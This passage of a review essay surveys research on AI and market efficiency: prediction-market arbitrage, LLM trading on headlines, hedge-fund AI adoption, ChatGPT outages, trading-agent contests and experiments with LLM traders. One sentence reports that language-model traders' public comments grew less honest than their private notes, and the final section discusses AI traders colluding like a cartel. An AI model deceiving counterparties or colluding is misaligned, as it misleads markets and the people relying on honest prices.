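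The basket is also safe only if the rules guarantee that one of the three will win. If a late entrant has a 5 per cent chance, the basket is worth 95 cents and there is no gap. An agent that misreads the rules will mistake many such baskets for arbitrage.

### Getting paid before the event

Since November 2023, Polymarket has had a conversion tool that removes the wait for some baskets. It relies on the fact that two sets of contracts can pay the same amount whatever happens:

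| Winner | NO on Adams plus NO on Baker | $1 in cash plus YES on Clark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adams | $1 | $1 |
| Baker | $1 | $1 |
| Clark | $2 | $2 |

The tool lets a trader swap the first set for the second at any time. Suppose buyers are bidding 52, 34 and 17 cents for the three YES contracts, a total of $1.03. An offer to buy YES at 52 cents is the same as an offer to sell NO at 48, so the trader can buy NO on Adams for 48 cents and NO on Baker for 66, paying $1.14 in total. The tool turns these into $1 and a YES on Clark, which sells for 17 cents. The trader has made 3 cents within seconds and can use the same $1.14 again.

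There is no tool for the reverse swap, so when the YES prices add up to less than $1, as in the 95-cent basket, the trader has to buy every outcome and wait for the result. The two gaps on Polymarket are nearly identical but have very different capital costs. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) uses this difference to study how much the capital cost matters.

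In a replay of Polymarket's order books for a sample of hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, 2,098 gaps remained after fees on the side without a conversion tool and 36 on the side with one. In Polymarket's early years, when it had no conversion tool and traded through automated pools, gaps were about equally common on both sides. That comparison is weaker, because the venue was much smaller then and worked differently.

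Some of the 2,098 gaps were probably not errors, since a price below $1 may just compensate the buyer for waiting. In separate work, Gebele and Matthes found that delayed settlement produces such discounts and that conversion can shrink them. The comparison still holds, because the gaps without a tool stayed inside a wider cost band, and the extra width was the cost of capital.

In 366 of the 624 episodes used to measure how long gaps last, the gap was already open when the sampled hour began and still open when it ended. Among the rest, the median gap closed after 16 seconds on the side without a tool and after 8 seconds on the side with one, though the second figure comes from only five episodes. Many gaps therefore close within seconds, while others last an hour or more, presumably because the profit is too small to justify the wait or the effort.

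Gebele and colleagues then searched 259 million trades, up to the end of 2025, for traders who had taken these profits. They estimate a total of $1.118 million, 97 per cent of it made through the conversion tool. Traders who waited for settlement earned only $32,283, although such gaps were far more common. The conversion figure is partly an estimate because traders often kept some of the YES contracts they got back, which Gebele and colleagues had to value. Converting a full set of NO contracts straight into cash accounted for only $205,531.

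The median conversion made about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026, while more conversions lost money. Competition is the obvious explanation, though the mix of markets and the amount of trading also changed a great deal over those two years. A person couldn't make a living on 8 cents a trade, but a program can make that worthwhile if it finds enough trades. The ten most profitable accounts made about three-quarters of the money.

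Better exchange design could close the remaining gaps more reliably than better analysis. Gebele and colleagues built a tool for the reverse swap that needed only slightly more computation than the existing one. Polymarket would first have to finalize the list of possible winners, because it keeps spare slots for late entrants. A NO contract on an unused slot is certain to pay $1, so a badly designed tool would let traders collect free money. Kalshi instead releases part of the cash that a trader has tied up in contracts that can't all lose.

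### Finding the linked contracts

The three candidates appear under one question, so no one needs a language model to see that they belong together. Links between separate questions are harder to find. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) was the first large-scale search for such links, covering Polymarket questions that settled between April 2024 and April 2025.

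A football match might have one question on the result (A wins, a draw, B wins) and another on the margin (A wins by one goal, A wins by two or more, A doesn't win). Only four of the nine combinations of answers can happen. A wins exactly when one of the two winning margins happens, so the price of "A wins" should equal their combined price. If "A wins" trades at 60 cents and the margins at 20 and 35, a trader can buy both margins for 55 cents and NO on "A wins" for 40, a total of 95 cents, and collect $1 whatever the score.

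There are too many possible combinations of questions to compare them all. Saguillo and colleagues first grouped the questions by date and topic, using a model that turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then gave a language model pairs from the same group and asked it to list every combination of answers that could occur. If there were fewer combinations than there would be for unrelated questions, they treated the pair as linked. Human experts checked the results.

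The team estimated that traders made about $40 million in a year from all forms of arbitrage. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, the team's summary, reports that only about $95,000 of this came from linked questions, with traders exploiting 4 of the 11 linked pairs. Nearly all the rest came from baskets within a single question, where the link is obvious. Either the links that needed reading offered little profit, or hardly anyone was reading the questions to find them in 2024.

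A much larger search suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026) combined the venue's labels with automated reading of the settlement rules and found 1.9 million logical links among more than 255,000 contracts. The researchers then needed a test for whether a whole set of prices is consistent.

One contract might pay $1 if more than two inches of snow fall, and another $1 if more than three do. Either neither contract pays, only the first pays, or both pay. Consistent prices are an average of the payoffs in these three cases, weighted by their probabilities, so the first contract must cost at least as much as the second. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 45, a trader can make a sure profit by buying YES on two inches and NO on three for 95 cents. The pair pays $2 if the snowfall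 is between two and three inches, and $1 otherwise. Shi and colleagues prove that a sure profit exists whenever the prices of any number of linked contracts can't be such an average, and they use an optimisation program to find the best basket of contracts.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that found this kind of mispricing, with "more than three inches" trading above "more than two". It concluded that at least one price was wrong, gave more weight to the weather forecasts, and bought NO at 5 cents on an outcome that the market considered nearly certain. Unlike a basket, such a bet loses if the forecast is wrong. This one paid twenty times the stake, but the stake was less than 4 cents. The study also found that when models disagreed strongly with the market, they were wrong well over half the time but could still profit, because their rare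 wins paid so much.

Shi and colleagues replayed Polymarket's full order books and simulated a trader who bought every basket on offer and reused the money whenever a basket settled. This trader earned 3.5 per cent a week after spreads and fees. Compounded for a year, that would multiply the money about six times, which suggests that the strategy can't absorb much money. The simulation is also optimistic because the trader has no rivals and takes everything the order book displays. A real trader would miss many baskets and be left holding only part of others.

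Their most relevant result is that gaps lasted longer and drew fewer traders where the links were harder to find and the baskets harder to buy. The profit rule predicts this if analysis cost was protecting the gaps. It is less clear how much of the protection came from analysis cost alone, because a basket that takes a lot of reading to find will often need more orders too, and cheap reading doesn't make those orders easier to execute.

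Mistakes in the reading are expensive too. A trader who pays 95 cents for a basket gains 5 cents if the link is true, but loses all 95 if the link is false and the basket pays nothing. If every mistake cost the full 95 cents, the model would have to be right 95 per cent of the time to break even.

### Forty million dollars or three hundred thousand

Gebele and colleagues applied their own method to the same twelve months as Saguillo and colleagues and got $291,424, less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. The two studies count different things:

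| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YES and NO on the same answer | Counted, $10.6 million | Left out |
| Baskets across the answers to one question | Counted, $29 million | Counted only if they meet the rules below |
| Time allowed for buying the basket | About half an hour | About ten seconds before a conversion, or ten minutes if held to settlement |
| Unlikely answers missing from the basket | Allowed, at an estimated cost | Not allowed |
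| Total | About $40 million | $291,424 |

The time limit matters because prices move. Someone who buys Adams at 50 cents, waits twenty minutes, and then buys Baker and Clark for 45 cents after some news has paid 95 cents for the basket. But for those twenty minutes they were betting on Adams, and the basket might have cost $1.05. The generous method counts such trades as arbitrage when the total happens to come in under $1.

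Leaving out pairs of YES and NO on the same answer also seems right, because Polymarket runs a single order book for both. Gebele and colleagues compared the two sides using 308 million messages from a week in May 2026 and found that they were exact mirror images, apart from 20 glitches in the data feed. But the strict method will miss some real arbitrage, for instance when a patient trader needs 15 minutes to collect a basket at good prices. It also leaves out baskets that link different questions.

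I would trust the smaller figure more as a measure of profits that traders locked in, and the larger one as a rough ceiling.

The year's arbitrage was small either way. Traders put more than $3.7 billion through Polymarket on the 2024 elections alone, and $291,424 is less than 0.01% of that.

### Sixteen seconds in a basketball game

In basketball markets, the link between some contracts is common knowledge. A team that wins by two or more points has also won, so a contract on that margin should never cost more than the contract on its win. The same rule applies to every game, so a programmer has to work it out only once.

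Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the best prices on 173 NBA games between 4 February and 4 March 2026. They found 290 moments when a trader could bet on one team to win, and on the other to win or lose by no more than a set margin, for less than $1 in total. At least one of these bets pays $1 whoever wins. Nearly all the gaps appeared during play, mostly in the last minutes, when a single basket can move every price. The median gap lasted 16 seconds. The median return was 101 basis points, equivalent to paying 99 cents for a dollar.

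In 77 per cent of cases, too few contracts were available for a trader to spend even $100. Those cases averaged about 15 pairs of contracts, for a profit of about 15 cents at a cent a pair. A trader who caught all 290 gaps, spending up to $100 on each, would have made $559.59 in the month, or just over $3 a game.

Polymarket charged no fees on these games, and a cost of even 1 per cent would have eliminated about half of the gaps. Cheng and colleagues checked each market only every four or five seconds, so they missed the shortest gaps, and they counted only the contracts available at the best price. An older experiment suggests that the displayed amounts can be too low. In *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, Rothschild and Pennock placed more than $3,000 of randomised trades and found far more willing counterparties than the published orders showed.

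Even so, low trading volume limits the profit from these gaps. The same games had 5,074 contracts on individual players' points, rebounds and other statistics, the kind of neglected market where cheap analysis ought to be profitable. Each contract attracted an average of 13 trades, worth $253 in total. An agent that somehow made 5 per cent on every dollar traded would have earned about $13 per contract, or $64,000 from all of them.

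### The same event on two venues

Price gaps between identical contracts on different exchanges have lasted the longest, though they should be the easiest to close. Rothschild and Pennock found gaps worth 1 to 5 per cent after costs, which could persist for months even when trading was heavy.

One reason is that the contracts are often not quite identical. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, first used text similarity to find candidate matches across venues. Text similarity could not reliably distinguish equivalent contracts from those where one only implied the other, so a language model then compared the candidates' cut-off times, the sources that decide the result, the dispute procedures and any special conditions.

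Polymarket decides who gets paid through a system in which anyone can propose an outcome, others can challenge it, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputes. When Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, Polymarket's rules allowed a payout on only one of them. A trader who had bet on one player there and the other elsewhere could have won both bets or neither, depending on how each venue settled. Reading the rules with a cheap AI agent helps a trader spot such differences, but it can't predict how token holders will vote. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) cites work reporting that traders have also manipulated the settlement of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, but not the fifteen-minute ones.

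The other reason is that the trade ties up capital. A trader with YES on one venue and NO on another is sure to receive a dollar, but neither venue will pay it out early because each holds only half of the pair. Gebele and Matthes found that price differences persisted even after accounting for trading costs.

PredictIt, the American exchange whose odds on Hillary Clinton were so far from Betfair's in 2016, adds caps and fees, and *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Zitzewitz, 2026) uses it as the test case. The Clinton trade was profitable even after fees. If she had won, PredictIt would have taken 4 cents of the 40-cent profit on each contract and then 5 per cent of the withdrawal, leaving about 91 cents for a pair that cost 80. But the $850 cap allowed only 1,416 contracts, so the guaranteed profit was about $160, which hardly justified opening accounts in two countries,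 even for someone allowed to.

Fees mattered more in races with many candidates. Suppose ten candidates each trade at 11 cents, so the prices add up to $1.10. Buying NO on all ten costs $8.90 and pays $9.00. PredictIt took 10 per cent of the profit on each winning contract and gave no credit for the losing one. The nine winners each made 11 cents, so the fees came to 9.9 cents. The trader was left with a tenth of a cent, before the charge for withdrawing the money.

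### Bettors who overpay

A price can also be wrong without contradicting another price, and on Kalshi it tends to be wrong in a predictable direction. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people buy too much YES in markets that mostly settle NO. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found a related pattern there, with cheap contracts winning less often than their prices imply. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) used 23 million Kalshi trades on game winners and also concluded that the prices are not reliable probabilities.

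In markets about a single company or person, some traders are likely to know the answer, and market makers lose money to them. Bartlett and O'Hara were trying to explain why market makers still charged only slightly more in those markets and earned twice as much per contract. The market makers' gains from overpaying bettors more than covered their losses to traders who knew the answer.

Suppose a contract with a 6 per cent chance of paying sells for 10 cents, and one buyer in fifty knows that it will pay. The market maker loses 90 cents to that buyer and makes an average of 4 cents from each of the others, a profit of about 2 cents a contract. If the other forty-nine learned to pay no more than 6 cents, the market maker would lose almost 2 cents a contract by selling to everyone at 6 cents, and would have to raise the price or leave.

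These bettors are the noise traders of the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Retail products already let agents trade events for their owners, and these agents could correct some of the bettors' bias. The cost of analysis can't be protecting this error, since "buy NO" takes no reading. To collect the profit, a trader has to post offers, wait for optimists to accept them, and bear losses to better-informed traders. An agent can do that, but it would be competing with professional market makers.

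### How far the results travel

Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) puts weekly volume in May 2026 at $4 billion on one leading American prediction exchange and $1.6 billion on another major platform. The second platform had traded about $50 million a week two years earlier. Such fast growth makes every trend in the data hard to interpret, including the fall in profit per conversion. Sport makes up 81 per cent of Kalshi's volume and 37 per cent of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. People betting on their own team may leave pricing errors that fund managers would not.

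The larger difference is that a prediction market contract has a settlement date and pays either nothing or a dollar, so a trader who has read the rules correctly knows what a basket is worth and when the money will come. Most shares have neither a settlement date nor a fixed payoff. Royal Dutch and Shell had a fixed ratio but no date, and ordinary shares don't even have the ratio, which leaves traders with the statistical problem that Da and colleagues described. Options, bonds and different classes of share in the same company are closer to prediction markets, because their contracts also tie prices together. But professionals have been reading those contracts for decades, so a first careful reading is unlikely to find the gaps that remain.

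## Early field evidence from investors who use AI

Ordinary investors have had cheap access to language models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most studies of how investors use them are about company news, because a model can judge thousands of headlines a day at almost no cost. Researchers can fairly easily show that a model can find price gaps in the news, or that funds using one made money, but to show that AI closed a gap, they also have to work out how prices would have moved without it.

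### Trading on headlines

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have read about the outcomes. When news came out overnight, a simulated trader bought the shares at the next opening if GPT-4 had rated the news good, and shorted them if it had rated the news bad.

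GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of the first price jump on 93 per cent of days, but that jump is over before the market opens, so the trader earned money only from later price moves. Prices kept moving in the direction GPT-4 had indicated, which brought in 34 basis points on the first day, 19 on the second and nothing measurable after that. Trading on GPT-3.5's readings gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4, and trading on the oldest models' readings lost money.

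Most of the drift was in small companies. Among the smallest, shares with good news beat shares with bad news by about 98 basis points the next day, compared with about 17 for the rest. The largest companies' shares did not drift after bad news. Prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results at once, but drifted by 26 basis points after share dealing by company insiders and by 34 after presentations at healthcare conferences.

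The strategy turns over 190 per cent of its capital every day, so a round-trip cost of 10 basis points reduces the daily return by 19 basis points. The middle column below follows from this calculation, and the last column gives the results that Lopez-Lira and Tang report.

| Cost of a round trip, basis points | Daily return after costs, basis points | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
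| 0 | 34 | About 700% |
| 5 | 24.5 | Over 300% |
| 10 | 15 | Over 100% |
| 20 | −4 | Loss |

The strategy broke even at a cost of about 18 basis points. If a $10 share has a 2-cent spread, buying and selling it once costs 20 basis points. Trading less often barely helped, because the news was stale within two days. Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have used the strategy. Reading the news cost almost nothing, so execution costs still protected this inefficiency, as did the difficulty of selling short on bad news.

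The strategy's profit also shrank. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), treats it as documented that the predictability weakens as the technology spreads. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their own evidence suggestive, which is more accurate. The largest drop came before ChatGPT was available, whereas a decline caused by AI should have followed its spread. Some funds could use ChatGPT's predecessor through OpenAI's programming interface from March 2022, but GPT-4 only came out in 2023.

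The samples are also short. A Sharpe ratio measured over one quarter has a standard error of about 2, and one measured over five months about 1.6. The first and last figures are so about two standard errors apart, and the drop from 2023 to 2024 could easily be chance. A decline concentrated in the shares that AI users trade most would be much better evidence.

Gaps of this kind can also close without language models. The earnings drift in large companies' shares did, although UCLA Anderson Review reports that two newer studies found it again and a third criticised those two. By contrast, *The Inefficient Pricing of News* finds that prices respond slowly to the part of the news that economic figures don't predict, and that the resulting profits are much larger than those from the earnings drift. But the size of the average profit doesn't show whether the gap has been shrinking.

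### Hedge funds that adopted AI

Large American investment firms must report their shareholdings every quarter. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), Sheng, Sun and colleagues used these reports to infer which hedge funds rely on AI. They had ChatGPT assess companies from the transcripts of their conference calls with investors, then measured how much of each fund's trading these assessments explained that ordinary financial figures did not. By this measure, 21 per cent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40 per cent in 2023 and nearly 60 per cent in 2024.

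After ChatGPT's release, a hedge fund at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more, after adjusting for risk, than one at the 25th. Trades in line with ChatGPT's assessment returned 2.57 per cent a quarter, compared with 0.35 per cent for trades that went against it. Small and young hedge funds made no significant gains, and neither did other kinds of investment firm. The funds that gained most had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. The model was cheap for all of them to use, so the remaining cost of analysis must have been the staff and data needed to use it well.

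The measure can't distinguish a fund that used ChatGPT from one whose analysts read the same call and reached the same view. Comparing funds before and after ChatGPT's release helps, as does a survey in which managers who said they used AI tended to score higher. The estimate for 2022 still looks high, given that ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

Even if the measure is right, higher returns for AI users mean there was still an inefficiency for them to profit from. If AI is closing that inefficiency, their advantage should shrink as adoption rises, as it does in the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Sheng and colleagues do find that prices became more efficient as hedge funds used AI, and that less informed traders were at a greater disadvantage at first.

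The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu of hedge funds whose strategy descriptions mention AI techniques for predicting prices, mostly machine learning from before ChatGPT. These funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month before 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero for both early and late adopters.

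AI closing gaps would produce this pattern of returns, but these funds' own orders are unlikely to have moved prices enough to close them. The funds held only about $12 billion in 2024 and mostly traded in large, liquid markets. Rivals may have used similar methods without advertising them. Luck could also explain part of the early lead, since very few such funds existed at the time.

The evidence on crowding in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) changed between versions. The 2025 abstract reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did. The 2026 summary instead gives an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of AI funds, against 0.124 for other funds, which suggests that AI funds trade on different signals from one another.

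### When ChatGPT stops working

ChatGPT sometimes goes down for minutes or hours, at times unrelated to the stock market. Researchers can compare trading during these outages with trading at other times to see what investors do when they lose the tool, without having to guess which investors use it.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, with larger falls for companies that had just released news and for those whose owners trade often. Price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price, also fell, as did the variance of returns. Market makers move their prices more when they suspect they are trading with better-informed traders, so the lower price impact suggests that fewer informed traders were active.

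Private investors account for part of the effect. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares five-minute intervals during outages with similar intervals at other times and finds that private investors traded 5.6 per cent less during the outages. The drop didn't depend on company news, because it remained on days when a company had none.

Lower volume alone doesn't show that prices got worse, because the missing traders may have been noise traders. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think that AI produces both informed and noise trading. They found that AI-written content improved price discovery, the process by which prices take in information, on Seeking Alpha, a website with edited investment articles, but amplified noise trading on WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum.

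*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* tests more directly whether prices reflect news more slowly during an outage, using variance ratios. If a price reflects half of each piece of news in one minute and the other half in the next, its moves tend to continue, and the variance of two-minute returns is 1.5 times what it would be if successive moves were unrelated. If the price reflects the news at once, the ratio is 1. In the study, the ratio rises during outages, so prices were adjusting more slowly.

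Outages still don't measure how AI changed prices compared with the years before it existed. Someone who now relies on ChatGPT to read announcements might have read them unaided in 2021, but can't go back to doing so during a short outage. The outage would then slow the response of prices to announcements even if AI had never sped it up. Investors who switch to another model during an outage would instead make AI's effect look too small.

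The same study therefore also uses the outages to identify the companies whose shares depend most on ChatGPT users, and compares these shares with others before and after ChatGPT's launch. Prices of the more exposed shares became more efficient, but the improvement peaked in October 2023, about ten and a half months after the launch, and then faded. The proposed explanation is that AI users make the same mistakes at the same time, and that these errors begin to outweigh the benefit as more people use the tool. The comparison shows that AI closed a gap only if the exposed shares did not differ from the others in some other way that affected their efficiency after 2022. An obvious worry is that the exposed shares may be ones popular with private investors, since trading in such shares changed a lot in those years.

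Models from different companies don't always make the same mistakes. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models read the same news headlines and found that they often disagreed about what the news meant for the share price. When the models disagreed more, small companies' shares drifted further after earnings announcements, and large companies' shares were slower to react at first. The models may simply disagree more about news that is hard to interpret, which people would also take longer to price. But Cheng, Hu and Li use ChatGPT outages to argue that the models themselves contribute to the delay.

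### Models that trade by themselves

Several public contests let language models trade with real or simulated money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, and most lost some of it. One of the nine models in DeepFund made a profit over 24 trading days, during which the S&P 500 fell by 6.9 per cent. In LiveTradeBench, the model with the best return on shares lost more than 30 per cent on prediction markets. The first version of StockBench reported that most models failed to beat simply holding the shares, but the revised version reported that most succeeded.

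These contests are too short to show much. A test on past data can cover decades, but a language model may have learned what happened from its training data. *Profit Mirage*, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratios of AI trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent when the test covered periods after the models' training data ended. One way to avoid this problem is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. A strategy based on such models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for strategies based on two ordinary models, so somewhat more than half of the apparent skill remained.

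Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models in three periods: 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, and did not include the strongest available. Every fifth trading day, each agent received prices and headlines for 56 of the largest American companies and chose what to buy and sell. Wang often hid the companies' names and the dates to make it harder for the models to recognise the past.

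None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3 per cent a year. Wang also replaced each trade with a trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' results ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where chance would give the 50th. When Wang reran two models without headlines, or with headlines about the wrong companies, they earned about as much as before.

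Differences between models were hard to separate from chance. In 2026, the best model returned 8.7 percentage points more than the worst. But two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, so the results of a contest that runs each model once are mostly luck.

Much of the apparent profit in earlier tests may come from a timing error. Companies often announce results just after the market closes at 4 p.m., and a test that matches headlines to prices by date can pair a 4:05 headline with that day's closing price. Wang tested a rule that buys for a day after good earnings news and shorts after bad. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade in 2026. When it could trade only from the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points. The difference comes from the overnight price jump, which no trader can earn by reading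 the headline afterwards.

Wang asked one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved during 2022 without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. But its forecasts were no better when it could see the companies' names, so they apparently didn't rely on memory.

Poor results in a contest don't show that AI has closed the gaps, because a badly designed agent would lose money in an inefficient market too. Wang's tests of the headlines are more useful. Across the three periods, none of 22 combinations of news type and direction, such as bad earnings news or good analyst ratings, predicted the next day's return from the opening onwards at the usual significance level. Two of those periods came almost entirely before ChatGPT, so AI probably had little left to close in the largest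 companies. This fits Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that the drift was mostly in small ones.

A faster agent might do better than Wang's. In 2026, the shares of ten heavily covered companies moved 0.40 per cent in the direction of earnings and guidance news within about an hour. A trade made at that point and held to the next day's close earned another 0.41 per cent after costs, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or a worthwhile profit.

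Some studies find that AI models give better results with human help. In a live evaluation, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that simple questions produced weak and unstable recommendations, and that the models performed reliably only with structured prompts and a person to correct their mistakes. That would restore part of the cost of analysis, since someone must be able to recognise errors.

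### Who lets agents trade

Agents already trade for private investors, though usually within narrow limits. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a service that the investing app Public launched in September. A customer explains a strategy, such as buying a fund if the odds of an interest rate cut pass some level, and the AI turns it into fixed rules. The customer must approve the rules, and the agent can't trade outside them.

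This saves the customer from programming and watching the market, but the customer still has to come up with the idea. Such agents would close gaps that many people know about but can't act on quickly enough. They would do much less about gaps that nobody has noticed, where cheap analysis should help most.

Other agents have more freedom. Wang cites a six-month record of thousands of agents that trade their users' own money, and Lopez-Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, mentions GPT-based strategies that manage $50 million. These sums are small for the stock market, but may not be for the small companies where the headline drift was strongest.

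St. Clair found that professional trading desks are slower to hand over control to AI, although most hedge funds apparently already use it for analysis. In these firms, AI affects prices mainly through the people who read its output, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Studies based on holdings or outages have to infer AI's effect.

Giving agents more control could have drawbacks. All five of the models that traded actively in Wang's test favoured shares with good news, although good news didn't predict the following week's returns. They also reduced their holdings sharply when markets fell. In the simulation of the 2020 crash, the agents had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14 per cent at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42 per cent in shares. A simple rule in the prompt could change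 how much they held, but none of the rules Wang tried improved their choice of shares.

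## Experiments and simulations with AI traders

Researchers who study live markets seldom know an asset's true value. In an experiment, they can set that value, decide what each AI trader knows about it, and measure how far the final price is from it.

### Whether prices gather what the traders know

AI traders price an asset well when they all have the same accurate information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market where language models trade alongside noise traders, who order random amounts. As language models replaced more of the noise traders, the price followed the asset's value more closely. Some of that improvement probably came just from having fewer noise traders. If the shared information had been wrong, the language models would presumably have pushed the price away from the asset's value.

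Reaching the right price is harder when each trader knows something different. In a double auction, buyers and sellers post offers, but each buyer knows only what the item is worth to them, and each seller only what it costs them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that language models in such auctions converge less well than people on the price that balances supply and demand.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether agents can infer what others know from their trades. Three language-model agents took turns trading a contract that paid £1 if a fictional company's profits passed a certain level. Whether it paid out depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. All the agents knew the rule linking the facts to the payout. Each privately knew one or two of the facts, and together they always knew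 enough to determine the payout. The agents could always trade with an automated market maker, so they didn't have to find a counterparty.

In the easiest version, the contract pays if at least two of three facts are "yes", and all three are "yes". The first agent to trade knows one "yes", so it puts the chance of payment at 75 per cent and moves the price to 75 pence. It would have moved the price to 25 pence if its fact had been "no", so the next agent can infer the first "yes", add its own, and move the price to £1.

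In the hardest version, each agent knows the other two agents' facts but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two facts are "yes". Call the facts A, B and C. All are "yes", so the contract is worthless, and the agents can find this out as follows:

1. The first agent knows that B and C are "yes" but not whether A is, so it sets the price at 50 pence. If B and C had both been "no", it would have known that the contract was worthless. Everyone can therefore infer that at least one of them is "yes".
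2. The second agent knows that A and C are "yes" and also chooses 50 pence. If C had been "no", it would have inferred that B was "yes", known the answer, and moved the price to zero or £1. Its choice therefore shows that C is "yes".
3. The third agent already knows that A and B are "yes". It can now conclude that all three are, and sell until the price is near zero.

The useful clue in the second step is a price that didn't move.

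Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models of varying ability. In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the right answer of nearly 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. People also struggle with problems that need more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth analysed 664 experimental markets with human traders and found that prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

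Most of the conditions Galanis varied made no detectable difference to accuracy. He let some agents post public comments, told some to plan ahead and others to think only of the current round, and ran markets for three, six or nine rounds. The starting price had no effect on average, but in the hardest version, markets that started closer to the truth were more likely to end with an extreme error.

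In theory, comments, planning and extra rounds shouldn't matter if the traders are fully rational, but these agents were not. They revealed more of their private information in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets where the last agent still had trades to make after round 6. They seem to have treated those rounds as possible endings instead of working out when their own last trade would be.

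Teams of models with higher benchmark scores were more accurate on average, mainly because they avoided extreme errors, but the median market barely improved. Agents with higher scores made more profit, but an agent's profit fell as the average score in its market rose. The average agent lost £46 of its £1,000, and only the agent that traded third made a profit, of about £20.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets, first telling the agents what had and hadn't mattered in the earlier ones. Accuracy did not improve, but the agents' public comments became less honest, and shorter relative to their private notes.

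In April, he repeated the test in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models available. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 10 pence of the true value.

| Version | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

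The stronger models failed differently in the hardest version. Across all the January teams, 30 per cent of these markets ended close to the wrong answer and 38 per cent ended near 50 pence, compared with 10 per cent and 66 per cent in April. That is safer for the traders, but an outsider still learns nothing from a price near 50 pence. AI labs have released newer models since April, so the limit on what they can solve may already have changed.

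### Trading too little on good information

AI traders that know the right price can still leave the market price wrong by trading too cautiously. In their work on algorithmic collusion, Dou and colleagues studied this in a version of Albert Kyle's 1985 market model. A few informed traders learn what the asset is worth, while noise traders order at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and uses it to set the price. The more the informed traders buy on good news, the more the price rises and the less each of them earns per unit. A cartel would trade less than competing traders because it would take into account how each member's orders reduce the others' profits, which competing traders ignore.

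In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculated the benchmarks for two informed traders. The table uses their figures for competition and a cartel. The other numbers follow from the same model with the market maker's pricing rule held fixed. Profits are scaled so that profit under competition is 100.

| | Units each trader orders per $1 of news | Price change per $1 of news | Profit per trader |
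| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 0.71 | 67 cents | 100 |
| In between | 0.60 | 57 cents | 111 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | 50 cents | 112.5 |

The cartel leaves half of the news out of the price, while competition leaves out a third. The collusion index measures where a market lies between the two:

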